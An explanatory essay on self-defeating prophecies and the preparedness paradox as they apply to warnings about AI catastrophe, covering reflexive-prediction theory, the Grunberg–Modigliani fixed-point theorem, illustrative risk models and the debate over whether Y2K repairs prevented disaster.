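# Self-defeating prophecies and the preparedness paradox in warnings about AI catastrophe

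## What does it mean for a warning to change what it predicts?

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that turns out false because people believed it and acted on it. A self-fulfilling prophecy comes true for the same reason. A public warning of disaster can become either, and people have raised both possibilities about warnings of an AI catastrophe, which usually means mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The cause could be people's misuse of AI systems or misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. These warnings raise both concerns because they rest on the claim that AI will be very powerful. Readers may respond to that claim with precautions, which would make the warning look mistaken if they succeeded. They may also respond with an AI race, in which developers or states hurry, and may cut precautions, for fear that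 a rival will be first.

Suppose an engineer inspects an old dam and tells the town below that it will fail in the next big flood. The council believes her, lowers the reservoir and pays for a new spillway. Two winters later the flood comes and the dam holds. Some residents thank the engineer, but others look at what the spillway cost them and decide she frightened the town over nothing.

Suppose a physicist publishes a warning that within twenty years some country will build a device that can blind every radar on a continent, and that a war will follow. Two hostile neighbours that have so far spent nothing on the idea each open a laboratory, because their ministers assume the other side has read the warning too. After eight years both have the device, neither has finished testing the safeguards against accidental use, and war breaks out. The physicist's prediction was correct, but the war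 might well not have happened if he hadn't published it.

### Where the names come from

The dam is an old type of case. The Cambridge logician Venn discussed the prophet Jonah in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, a chapter of his nineteenth-century book on probability. Jonah announced the destruction of Nineveh, the people repented, and the city survived. Venn granted Jonah perfect foresight and argued that the trouble came from announcing the prediction. Publishing the *Nautical Almanack* doesn't affect the planets, but a forecast of what people will do gives them a new motive once it reaches them. A forecaster who keeps quiet can still be right.

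Elsewhere in the same book, Venn called such prophecies "suicidal" and gave a hypothetical example from insurance. A stay in Madeira harms nine Englishmen in ten but helps nine consumptives in ten. An insurer that charges travellers the rate for Englishmen does well enough until the consumptive Englishmen see the tables, present themselves as consumptives and pay the lower premium. Their response to the tables changes the mix of people behind the figures, which makes the figures wrong.

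In sociology, the phrase "suicidal prophecy" goes back to a 1936 paper by Robert K. Merton. His 1948 paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* mentions it only in a footnote, as the counterpart of the process that interested him more. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false belief about a situation, and the belief prompts behaviour that makes it true. In his parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is solvent and thriving until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten others, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Whoever started the rumour can then point to the failed bank as proof of having been right all along. In another of Merton's examples, close to the physicist's, two nations are convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and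 the resulting stockpiles help to bring the war about.

Philosophers also call this the "Oedipus effect". Popper (1957), in *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from pseudo-science, recalled introducing the term for the influence of a theory, expectation or prediction on the event it predicts or describes. In the myth, an oracle tells Laius that his son will kill him, so Laius abandons the baby. Because of this precaution, Oedipus grows up not knowing his father and later kills him, taking him for a stranger.

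Later writers often use Popper's term, the "Oedipus effect", as a synonym for the self-fulfilling prophecy. Examples include *The self-fulfilling prophecy and the sciences of man* (2019), a philosophy blog post, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a handbook chapter by the sociologist Biggs (2011). Popper's own wording is broader and covers predictions that help prevent an event as well as those that help cause it, so the dam is as good an example as the radar device.

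### The steps, and the test

The same prediction can defeat or fulfil itself, depending on what the listener wants and can do. In the blog post, a father warns his daughter that she will fail her exam if football keeps taking up her time. She may study more and pass, or she may decide, now that he has presented her with a choice, that she wants a career in football, and fail. In Merton's example, a student is so sure he will fail that he worries instead of studying, and fails.

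Biggs sets out the self-fulfilling kind as a causal sequence:

1. Someone believes that a thing has a certain property.
2. Because of the belief, that person acts in a certain way.
3. Because of the action, the thing comes to have the property.

He also requires that the outcome would have been different if the person had believed something else. A teacher who mistakes an ordinary pupil for a gifted one may teach her better, and the pupil may then do well. But if the pupil would have done equally well under a teacher who thought her mediocre, the first teacher's belief did not cause her success.

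The suicidal prophecy, which Biggs calls the mirror image of the self-fulfilling prophecy but doesn't cover, differs only at the third step. The council believes the dam will fail, so it builds a spillway, and the spillway prevents the failure. The same test applies. If the council had believed the dam was sound, it would have built nothing and the dam would have failed.

That last clause is hard to establish because it describes a counterfactual, what would have happened without the warning or the precaution, which nobody in the town saw. Perhaps the old dam would have stood. In that case the engineer raised a false alarm, a warning of a danger that would not have materialised even without precautions, and her prediction was wrong rather than self-defeating.

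The test also helps with the physicist, whose case does not quite fit Merton's definition. Merton requires the belief to be false at the start, as it was with the bank. The belief that some country would build the device may not have been false, since a third state might have built it in thirty years. Biggs recognises this kind of difficulty and refers to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different one would have produced a different reality. So we only need to ask whether the two neighbours would have built the device, and built it so fast, without the article. Critics who say that warnings about AI helped to inspire the founding of AI companies are making the same kind of counterfactual claim, which needs the same kind of evidence.

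### A change in the world and a mistake about it

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to conclude, after prevention has worked, that the danger was never serious. People easily confuse it with the self-defeating prophecy because the two often occur together. A warning that a dam will fail is self-defeating if it prompts repairs that keep the dam standing. The preparedness paradox arises only if the people living below the dam then conclude that it was never in serious danger.

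Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires that at least some of the people involved fail to see that their own belief produced the result. Depositors who have just ruined a sound bank, for example, think it was unsound all along. Driving on the left in Britain does not qualify, because every driver knows that he keeps left only because the others do. The preparedness paradox looks like the same mistake in the opposite direction. Townspeople whose precautions prevented a disaster overlook the effect of those precautions and conclude that their fear was false from the start.

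With warnings, though, there is good reason to keep the misjudgement out of the definition, because self-defeat and misjudgement can each occur without the other. If the whole town correctly credits the spillway for its safety, the engineer's prophecy has defeated itself and nobody has misjudged it. People can also make the mistake when nobody has prophesied anything. For example, a city builds a levee as ordinary public works, the river stays out for forty years, residents come to think the land doesn't flood, and developers cover it with houses.

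Sometimes both occur together. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh noted that people rarely talk about the ozone hole and acid rain anymore, and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about. But people had done a good deal to reduce both. The Year 2000 computer problem (Y2K), the fear that computers would mishandle dates from 2000 on, is more disputed, since people still argue over whether so little went wrong because of repairs or because the danger had been exaggerated.

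Two older usages can confuse readers. General Omar Bradley used the term "preparedness paradox" in 1949, according to the record of a congressional hearing about a toll crossing of San Francisco Bay. He meant that a country may bankrupt itself by spending too much on its army, but will have an army unfit for its missions if it spends too little. His version does not involve anyone misjudging a danger afterwards. The "prevention paradox", which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981, is that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low or moderate risk, because so few people are at high risk. For instance, older mothers are more likely to have a child with Down syndrome, yet most children with the syndrome have younger mothers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people used Rose's term for the complaint that lockdowns must have been needless because the predicted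 wave of infections had not come. If the lockdowns worked, that complaint is an example of the preparedness paradox instead.

### Why a heeded warning need not have been false

A prediction, in the plain sense, is an unconditional statement that something will happen, such as "The dam will fail in the next big flood." A conditional forecast says what will happen under certain conditions, such as "If nothing is done, the dam will probably fail in the next big flood." Suppose the council acts and the dam survives the flood. The prediction was false, but the dam's survival is no evidence against the conditional forecast, which covered only the case where the council did nothing. To warn people is to tell them about a forecast of harm when they might be able to act on it, usually in the hope that they will. A warning can be worded either way, but in ordinary speech the condition mostly goes unspoken.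 An engineer who tells a council that its dam will fail usually means that it will fail unless the council acts.

Venn saw that Jonah's unconditional prophecy was liable to falsify itself, and that the prophet could have avoided this by making a conditional statement that covered both repentance and its absence. A forecaster might instead try to allow for people's reaction in advance and publish an unconditional figure that stays right after they have reacted. Whether this is possible is a separate and more mathematical problem.

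When the council acts, a forecast conditional on inaction escapes refutation, but it isn't confirmed either. Anyone whose prediction has failed can also claim that an "if nothing is done" was implied all along. In the same lecture, Popper complained of soothsayers who predict so vaguely that they can hardly fail, and of theorists who reinterpret a refuted theory until it agrees with the evidence. Such a condition deserves the same suspicion unless the forecaster stated it beforehand, with some account of what would count as doing something.

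None of this helps much in the physicist's case. If he had written "unless the two countries sign a treaty, there will be a war", the countries would have signed no treaty and gone to war. His conditional forecast would look very well confirmed, but it would still leave out his own part in the result.

### What can follow a warning

In the table below, a danger is real if the harm would have come had nobody given the warning.

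| What people do | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore the warning | The harm comes. The prediction was right and did no good. | Nothing happens. This is a false alarm, and a cheap one. |
| They heed it, in a way that lowers the danger (or would, if there were one) | Little or no harm comes. This is the self-defeating prophecy, and the preparedness paradox may follow. | Nothing happens. This is a false alarm plus the cost of the precautions, which may get credit they have not earned. |
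| They heed it, in a way that raises the danger | The harm comes sooner, or is worse. The prediction was right and the warning did damage. | Harm comes that would not have come otherwise. This is Merton's bank run. |

The yes-or-no columns are a simplification, since most dangers are matters of probability. A dam with a one in three chance of failing in a big flood will probably survive the next big flood without repairs. A town can ignore a sound warning, see nothing happen, and wrongly conclude that the warning was mistaken. If the water came within inches of the top of the dam, the town has had a near miss, an event that could have been a disaster but did little harm.

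When people have acted on a warning, an onlooker sees much the same thing whether the original danger was real or imaginary. If a town prepares for a flood and little damage follows, the precautions may have worked, or there may have been little to prevent. If a warning about a rival starts an arms race that ends in war, the rival may have been a threat all along, or the race may have caused the war. People nonetheless tend to judge a warning by whether the disaster came. By that rule, an engineer whose warning saved a town was an alarmist, and whoever started the false rumour that ruined a sound bank in Merton's example was right about the bank.

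A single warning can also belong to two rows, because different readers may respond to it differently. The physicist's article might have prompted a third government to work on a treaty while the two neighbours were opening their laboratories. An article about dangerous AI can persuade a legislator to write rules and an investor to put money into the technology. Its overall effect then depends on how much each of them does.

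## Can a public forecast be accurate once people act on it?

The standard example, about wheat, was already common when the philosopher Roger Buck discussed it in a 1963 paper, and Harel (2026) also discusses it in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. An agricultural economist forecasts a glut and a sharp fall in the price. The growers believe him and put much of their land to other uses, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise a little. If the economist had expected this reaction, he could have published a higher price. But the growers would then have planted more, and that forecast might have been just as wrong.

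Under fairly mild assumptions, there is some price a forecaster could publish that would turn out right even after people reacted to it. The same is true of a published probability of disaster. But a forecast that stays accurate after people react may have done good or harm, and its accuracy doesn't show which.

### When a forecast counts as changing its own outcome

Philosophers call forecasts like the economist's "reflexive predictions", and they disagree about the definition. Buck set four conditions:

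1. The prediction's truth or falsity depended on whether the forecaster published it or kept it private.
2. Without that publication (or that secrecy), the people involved would not have held the beliefs that mattered.
3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least came as a surprise to the forecaster or to others discussing the case.

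The last condition fits the wheat economist but does not fit warnings well, because an engineer who warns a council about its dam hopes the council will act on the warning.

In 1973 another philosopher, G. D. Romanos, proposed a simpler definition, in which a prediction is reflexive if the way its author words and spreads it is a causal factor in its coming true or false. He counted publication as a causal factor if, in the right conditions, it is enough to bring the event about. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, found two faults in this definition. First, publication may be enough to produce an event that would have happened anyway, in which case the prediction has not fulfilled itself. Second, publication is hardly ever enough if chance plays any part in the outcome.

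He gives the example of an election between Smith and Jones. Smith leads by nine votes among people who have made up their minds, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Without a forecast, Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9 per cent, because he needs only one of the ten coins. But if an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, eighteen people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones, and his chance rises above 99.9 per cent. Although the announcement reverses the odds, it fails a test that requires it to be sufficient for Jones's victory, because all ten coins could still favour Smith.

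So Kopec asks only whether publication changes the probability of the event. This test suits warnings of catastrophe, which are mostly about risk. If a warning lowers the chance of a disaster from 60 to 40 per cent, it has made itself less likely to come true, whether or not the disaster then happens.

Harel thinks definitions of this kind are too broad because they include cases where nobody reacts to the prediction. Suppose a scholar predicts how many articles will appear this year in the open journals of his field, and publishes the prediction in one of them. His own article brings the total up to the number he predicted. Publishing the prediction made it true without anyone believing it and acting on it.

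### Harel's definition and a catastrophe that has never happened

Harel also objects that the earlier definitions rest on a counterfactual, which scientists cannot observe. He proposes to compare two periods instead. On his definition, a theory is self-defeating if:

1. its predictions of some variable were true in an earlier period, and its prediction of the same variable was false in a later one;
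2. in the later period, certain agents believed the prediction;
3. their belief explains their reaction; and
4. their reaction was causally sufficient to make the prediction false.

Suppose the wheat economist tests his theory privately for several seasons and gets the price right each time. Then he publishes, the growers cut back, and the price comes out higher than he predicted. His earlier successes give us some reason to blame the growers' reaction rather than the theory.

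In Harel's other main example, a physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days, and no existing technology can stop it. In response, an engineer invents something that can, and the asteroid misses. Harel uses the case to show that predictions can also defeat themselves outside the social sciences. Venn was right that an almanac does not affect the planets, but only because people cannot move planets.

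The asteroid example easily meets Harel's definition because the physics behind the prediction has a long record of success. A theory of AI catastrophe has no such record, because there has been no AI catastrophe to test it on. A theory that AI becomes catastrophic only above some level of ability does correctly imply that there was no catastrophe in 1990 or 2010. But so does a theory that the catastrophe never comes, so these trivial successes are no reason to prefer the alarming theory.

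Harel's example of the snow leopard falls in between. Decades ago, many scientists expected the species to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped listing it as endangered. A species can die out only once, but zoologists can at least check their methods against other species.

Suppose governments take expensive precautions against a predicted AI catastrophe and none occurs. Harel's fourth condition requires that the precautions were sufficient to prevent it. But they could have been sufficient even if there was nothing to prevent, just as a new spillway can be strong enough to save a dam that would have stood anyway. In the asteroid case, the record of physics rules this out because it gives us excellent grounds for thinking that the asteroid would have hit. That claim is also a counterfactual, though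 a very well supported one. Without such a record, we have to argue directly about what would have happened if governments had done nothing, which is the question Harel wanted to avoid. His test is useful for theories that scientists can check repeatedly, but it can't settle this case.

### The Grunberg and Modigliani theorem

The wheat economist seems to face an infinite regress, since each correction provokes a new reaction, which requires another correction. This regress had led people to believe that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved that it is always possible under certain assumptions.

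Suppose wheat always sells for between $2 and $10 a bushel. Without a forecast, the growers expect $8, plant heavily and drive the price down to $4. If the economist publishes a forecast, the growers believe it and plant accordingly, and the actual price is $12 minus the price they expect.

1. Assume that the economist can predict the price correctly as long as he keeps quiet. This isolates the effect of publication. Grunberg and Modigliani add that anyone who can do this must already know how the growers form their expectations and act on them, so their reaction to a forecast is knowable too.
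2. Write down the reaction function, a rule giving the actual outcome for each forecast that might be published. Here it is R(P) = 12 − P, where P is the published price. If he publishes $4, the price will be $8.
3. Look for a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it, so that R(P) = P. On a graph with published prices along the bottom and actual prices up the side, the fixed points lie where the curve of R meets the 45-degree line through the origin.
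4. Use the bounds. When the published price is $2, the actual price can't be lower, so the curve starts on or above the line. When the published price is $10, the actual price can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the line.
5. Assume continuity, meaning that R has no jumps. A curve that starts on or above a line and ends on or below it must then meet it somewhere. In this example, it does so at $6.

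If the economist publishes a forecast of $6, the growers plant the amount of wheat that makes the price $6. Grunberg and Modigliani proved the general result using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from topology, which also let them extend the proof to forecasts of several variables at once.

The theorem is about whether an accurate forecast exists. Buck took it to be about a forecaster who keeps correcting his forecast and eventually accounts for the growers' reactions, provided that his successive forecasts converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting mistake. In the wheat example, the economist never reaches an accurate forecast by correcting himself. He publishes $4 and sees a price of $8, then publishes $8 and sees $4, and keeps alternating between the two, although a forecast of $6 would have been accurate from the start.

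### Do the assumptions hold?

Grunberg and Modigliani thought that their conditions normally hold in practice. Critics have mostly accepted the proof and attacked the conditions, especially continuity. Harel collects several of their objections. Aubert pointed out in 1982 that a candidate's share of the vote cannot take every value. In a town with ten voters, for example, it can be 20 or 30 per cent but not 25. Øfsti and Østerberg added in the same year that voters respond to a forecast of 42.8752 per cent as if it were 43. In 1995 Henshel argued that demand can drop suddenly at certain prices. Shops charge $39.99 rather than $40, presumably because many customers balk at the round number. He suggested that the theorem might be flawless but not apply to anything.

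The objections about whole votes and rounding seem fairly harmless for a large electorate. If each step in the published figure moves only a few voters, the forecaster may miss by only a fraction of a point. The objection about whole votes matters even less for a forecast of disaster, since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1 even though the disaster either happens or doesn't. Henshel's point is more serious, because people who respond to a threshold can make the outcome jump a long way. Even then, an accurate forecast may exist. Continuity guarantees a fixed point, but a function with jumps can have one too, and Harel concludes that each case has to be examined separately.

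Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even under well-behaved conditions, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in a model of people trading under uncertainty, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. How far this result applies to disasters is unclear, but it is a reason not to assume that such conditions guarantee an accurate forecast.

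A forecaster may also be unable to find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that she would need to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe her. Suppose the wheat growers expect a price halfway between the published forecast and the $8 they expected anyway. The accurate forecast is then about $5.33 instead of $6. A forecaster who overestimates how far the growers will believe her will get the price wrong, even if she understands everything else about the wheat market.

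### Reactions nobody can predict, and reactions out of spite

Harel sorts reactions into three kinds. A reaction is weak if it is predictable and the people reacting are not trying to prove the forecast wrong. The growers' reaction in Buck's example is weak, as are the reactions that most of the literature discusses. When reactions are weak, an accurate public forecast may or may not exist.

In a strong reaction, people respond in a way that nobody could have predicted, but they are not trying to falsify the forecast. Harel's engineer reacts strongly because the physicist could not have known beforehand that the engineer would invent a way to stop asteroids. The physicist therefore can't write down a reaction function, and Harel concludes that an accurate public prediction is always impossible in such cases. He grants that inventions can make unpublished forecasts wrong too, but argues that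 a frightening prediction can prompt inventions that would otherwise be very unlikely.

"Always impossible" seems too strong, because a forecaster who cannot work out the right figure might still guess it by luck. In the asteroid case, though, luck would not have helped anyone who made a flat prediction. "It will hit" was false because the engineer believed it. If he had believed "It will miss", that would probably have been false too, because he would have had no reason to invent anything.

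A vicious reaction is one meant to make the forecast false. If the people reacting control the outcome, no public forecast can be right, because they can wait for the forecast and then choose a different outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani accepted this and compared it to a game of matching coins in which one player must show his coin first, but they doubted that it mattered much in practice. Harel is less sure. He imagines a ministry economist who sets the price of wheat and predicts how much growers will supply at that price. The growers think the price is too low, so they deliberately grow less than he predicted and accept a loss for a season. The shortage discredits him, and the minister raises the price. Harel suggests some real shortages under price controls may have started this way, but admits this would be hard to verify, since the firms would hide what they were doing.

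People who try to prevent a catastrophe are not vicious in this sense, even though their success would falsify an unconditional prediction of it. They want to avoid the disaster, and would be just as happy if a forecast of safety came true. An example of a vicious actor would be a company that delayed a product by a month purely to embarrass someone who had predicted its release date.

### Three forecasts of a disaster

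Let p be the published chance of a disaster, from 0 to 1, and let the reaction function give the actual chance after people have read the forecast. For simplicity, assume that publishing 0 has the same effect as publishing nothing. The formulas below are illustrations, not estimates of how anyone responds to warnings about AI.

In the precautions case, a forecast of p makes the actual risk 0.6 − 0.5p, because people do more to protect themselves when the forecast is more alarming. An accurate forecast must satisfy p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. Without the forecast, the risk would have been 0.6.

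In the race case, the risk would be 0.2 without a forecast, but a forecast of p makes rivals hurry and raises the risk to 0.2 + 0.5p. The forecast is accurate when p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which again gives p = 0.4.

In the threshold case, governments do nothing if p is below 0.3. If p is 0.3 or higher, they take precautions that cut the risk from 0.6 to 0.1.

| Published chance | Actual risk: precautions | Actual risk: race | Actual risk: threshold |
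|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A forecaster who publishes 0.4 is exactly right in both the precautions case and the race case, though she has cut the risk by a third in the first and doubled it in the second. We can't tell the two cases apart by checking her accuracy. Even if we could watch a thousand similar worlds and saw the disaster strike four hundred of them, we would learn only that 0.4 was the right number. To find out whether the warning helped, we would have to know what the risk would have been if she had said nothing.

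The accurate forecast also isn't the one that leaves people safest. In the precautions case, publishing 0.6, which was correct until people read it, would lower the risk to 0.3, while publishing a certainty of disaster would lower it to 0.1. A forecaster who cares about the outcome therefore has a motive to exaggerate. In the race case, she would do best to publish nothing. These figures assume that readers keep believing her, but they may stop after a few exaggerations, which would change the reaction function.

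In the threshold case, no published number is accurate. Any figure below 0.3 leaves the risk at 0.6, and any figure of 0.3 or more lowers it to 0.1. The theorem does not apply because the reaction function jumps across the 45-degree line without touching it. Even a forecaster who understood the danger and the governments perfectly could not publish one figure that would be correct, although she could give separate figures for action and inaction.

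The difficulty disappears if governments act at different thresholds. Suppose their thresholds are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, and each government that acts reduces the risk by the same amount. The risk then falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.1 as the forecast p rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and a forecast of about 0.31 is accurate. That forecast persuades only some of the governments to act. A forecast of 0.4 would persuade all of them and lower the risk to 0.1, but it would be inaccurate.

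A jump in the other direction causes a different problem. Suppose rivals start racing once p reaches 0.3, which raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.6. Both 0.1 and 0.6 are then accurate forecasts, and the forecaster's choice between them decides which risk people face. Merton's bank is similar, since depositors who expect it to survive and depositors who expect it to fail can both be right. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, "hermits". He finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even when no correct private one is possible. The main obstacle is then getting people to believe her.

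### Evidence for the theory behind a forecast

An accurate forecast doesn't show that a warning helped, and Kopec argues that if the forecast was published, its accuracy may not show that the forecaster's theory was right either. He measures evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. An observation supports the theory if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

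In his example, three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst's theory is that A will vote for X, so she predicts that X will win. If she tells nobody, X's chance of winning is 3/4 if the theory is true and 1/4 if it is false. The ratio is 3, so a win for X is decent evidence for the theory. If she announces the prediction and this makes B vote for X, the chances become 1 and 1/2, the ratio drops to 2, and a win is weaker evidence. With other reactions to the announcement, the ratio can rise to 4 or fall to 3/4, and in the latter case a win counts against her theory. If publication guarantees the predicted event whether or not the theory is true, the ratio is 1 and the event is no evidence either way.

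The same reasoning would apply to a predicted AI accident. Suppose someone publishes a theory that AI systems tend to escape human control, and its publication sets off a race in which developers skip safety tests. If skipping the tests makes a serious accident about equally likely whether or not the theory is true, such an accident is very weak evidence for the theory, even though its author predicted the accident.

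## Did repairs prevent a Y2K disaster, or was the danger exaggerated?

Shortly after 1 January 2000, John Koskinen, who had led the US government's work on Y2K, said experts had convinced him two years earlier that the world as we knew it would end if nobody did anything more about the problem. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) quotes him and argues that governments and companies wasted most of the money they then spent on Y2K.

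Koskinen's claim was about what would happen if people did no more. Because they did a great deal more, nothing that happened on the day could refute it. The relevant evidence comes from tests before the date and from places where people did little, and it differs by type of system. Repairs probably prevented serious failures in large business systems. But forecasters greatly overestimated the danger from chips inside equipment, and most small firms could safely have waited to make repairs until something broke.

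### The fault

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. Many assumed someone would replace their programs before the century ended.

Suppose a bank takes a deposit of £1,000 in July 1999, for one year at 5 per cent. Its program finds the length of the deposit by subtracting the first year from the second. With four-digit years, that is 2000 − 1999 = 1 year, and the interest is £50. With two-digit years, it is 00 − 99 = −99 years, and the customer appears to owe the bank £4,950 in interest. Other programs would have rejected the date and stopped, or passed the wrong answer on to other systems.

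Y2K remediation was the work of finding, repairing and replacing computer systems that could mishandle dates from the year 2000 on. In a repair called windowing, programmers kept two-digit years and picked a pivot year to determine the century. With a pivot of 50, for example, a program reads 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999 and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. Calculations that span 1999 and 2000 then come out right, although two programs with different pivots can still misread each other's dates.

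Embedded chips, the microprocessors inside equipment such as lifts, power stations and medical devices, were a separate worry. Nobody knew at first which ones used dates, and engineers often could not fix a faulty chip without replacing the equipment around it.

### From warnings to deadlines

Some early warnings achieved little. In *The Millennium Bug*, the Cambridge computer scientist Anderson (1999) describes one at a bank where he worked in 1986. His boss noticed that the bank's new accounting package used two-digit years, so 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day deposits and finally current accounts. Managers replied that the board had approved the package and nobody could change it. The boss resigned, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on repairs.

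The US government started late too, but between 1996 and 1999 it responded to the warnings with audits, rules and money. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the steps. A House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on the problem in April 1996 and began grading federal agencies on their progress. By early 1997 a purchasing rule generally required agencies to buy only products that could handle the new dates or be adapted to do so. From May 1997 agencies had to report every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office.

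The first of these reports showed that only 21 per cent of the critical systems at 24 major agencies were ready. OMB sorted the agencies into three tiers according to their progress, and in early 1998 it moved the deadline for finishing from November 1999 to March 1999. Thirteen of the 24 agencies met the new deadline. By December 1999, 99.9 per cent of critical systems were ready.

Many businesses would not discuss their Y2K tests, because they feared lawsuits over anything they said about their products and thought that sharing results with competitors might break antitrust law. In October 1998 Congress passed a disclosure act that limited their liability for statements made in good faith, and it also voted $3.35 billion in emergency funds for federal repairs. The stock-market regulator reminded publicly traded companies that anti-fraud rules covered what they told investors about Y2K.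 In July 1999 a second act discouraged frivolous lawsuits.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, includes several of these measures. The committee had taken part in the campaign, holding 35 hearings and writing hundreds of letters to companies and public bodies. The committee believed its letters helped move the problem from technicians to top managers.

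Britain and Australia ran similar programmes, and other countries joined later. About 120 governments sent delegates to a United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and Koskinen thought probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. By the next meeting, in June 1999, nearly all of the more than 170 countries present had begun a serious national effort.

There is little doubt that people believed the warnings and acted on them. The dispute is about whether their actions changed the outcome, which is the last step in Biggs's sequence.

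### What it cost and what broke

The Senate committee put the cost in the United States at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion for the federal government ($8.34 billion elsewhere in the same report). It also listed other estimates, which differ widely because organisations had never agreed on how to count the costs.

| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | about $100 billion | – |
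| Gartner Group, a consultancy | $150–225 billion | – |
| International Data Corporation, a research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | – | $500 billion |

Some of this money probably bought computers that organisations would have replaced a few years later anyway, so the true extra cost was lower.

Hundreds of faults surfaced in January 2000, and technicians corrected most of them quickly. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A ground station for US spy satellites did not work fully again until 3 January. A system that warns pilots of dangerous wind near airports failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather.

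The committee's long list of faults also includes a pump failure that left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heating and a fault that cut a Ukrainian nuclear plant's output by 45 per cent. The committee considered its sources reliable, but it could not check each incident or confirm that a date error had caused it. Repairs caused some of the faults. When a telephone company updated its software for Y2K, bugs in the new version filled Milwaukee's directory of government numbers with errors.

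According to the committee, experts projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips would fail. After tests in the last quarter of 1999, they expected a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, or one chip in 100,000, which is at least two thousand times lower. The committee presented the lower rate as something the tests had revealed, so the drop seems to reflect a correction to a bad estimate rather than the effect of repairs.

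### The case for exaggeration

Quiggin accepts that the fault existed and that repairs prevented some minor problems, but he criticises governments and companies for trying to remove every instance of the fault. He thinks most of them should have followed a policy of "fix on failure", waiting for something to break and then mending it. He would make exceptions for the few systems that an organisation cannot do without even briefly, such as an aircraft's navigation.

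Software always has bugs, he argues, and people are used to working around them. Where engineers can't tolerate a failure, they build independent backups or make the equipment fail safely, as when a level-crossing gate closes because the power is off. Leap years must have caused many date errors since the 1960s, yet nobody had reported a disaster. Embedded chips seemed even less likely to depend on the date. A device with such a chip would lose the date whenever someone changed its battery, so if it needed the date to work, it would have broken down long before 2000.

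Quiggin also thinks the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and accounting programs often deal with future dates, so faults should already have appeared. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was no critical failures, even without further repairs. This is a fairly good argument for doing less in the second half of 1999, but a much weaker one against the earlier work, because by then many large organisations had repaired the systems most likely to fail.

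Quiggin's best evidence comes from those who did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. That November a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. He says Eastern European countries ignored the problem almost entirely, as did many schools and small firms in English-speaking countries. Hardly any of them suffered. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had set up to coordinate the effort, defended the spending but agreed that late starters had so far done no worse than early ones.

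Quiggin argues that many capable managers overspent because they feared blame. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing broke, but might be sued if something did. A manager who recommended repairing everything ran almost no risk, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Quiggin adds that such lawsuits are most common in the United States and fairly common in other English-speaking countries, which were also the most alarmed. These incentives could have produced a consensus for repairs whether or not the danger was serious, so the consensus is weaker evidence of danger, though it was not necessarily wrong.

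Anderson reached a similar view on 11 December 1999, before the outcome was known. He sat on Cambridge University's Y2K committee, and in July 1998 he had told colleagues that there was perhaps a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption, such as a long failure of the power grid, and a 20 per cent chance of no measurable damage to the economy. The university then asked more than 150 departments, colleges and other bodies to list their equipment and either test it or write to the supplier.

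Most of the equipment was fine, and staff could correct most of the faulty machines by resetting the date by hand in January. One heart recorder would put the wrong date on its tapes, but doctors interpreted them immediately and filed only their own reports. The university replaced two electronic door systems, though Anderson noted that someone could have fitted an ordinary metal lock in half an hour. He concluded that none of the bugs would have seriously disrupted the university even if everyone had ignored them until January, and that small firms that did nothing were behaving quite rationally.

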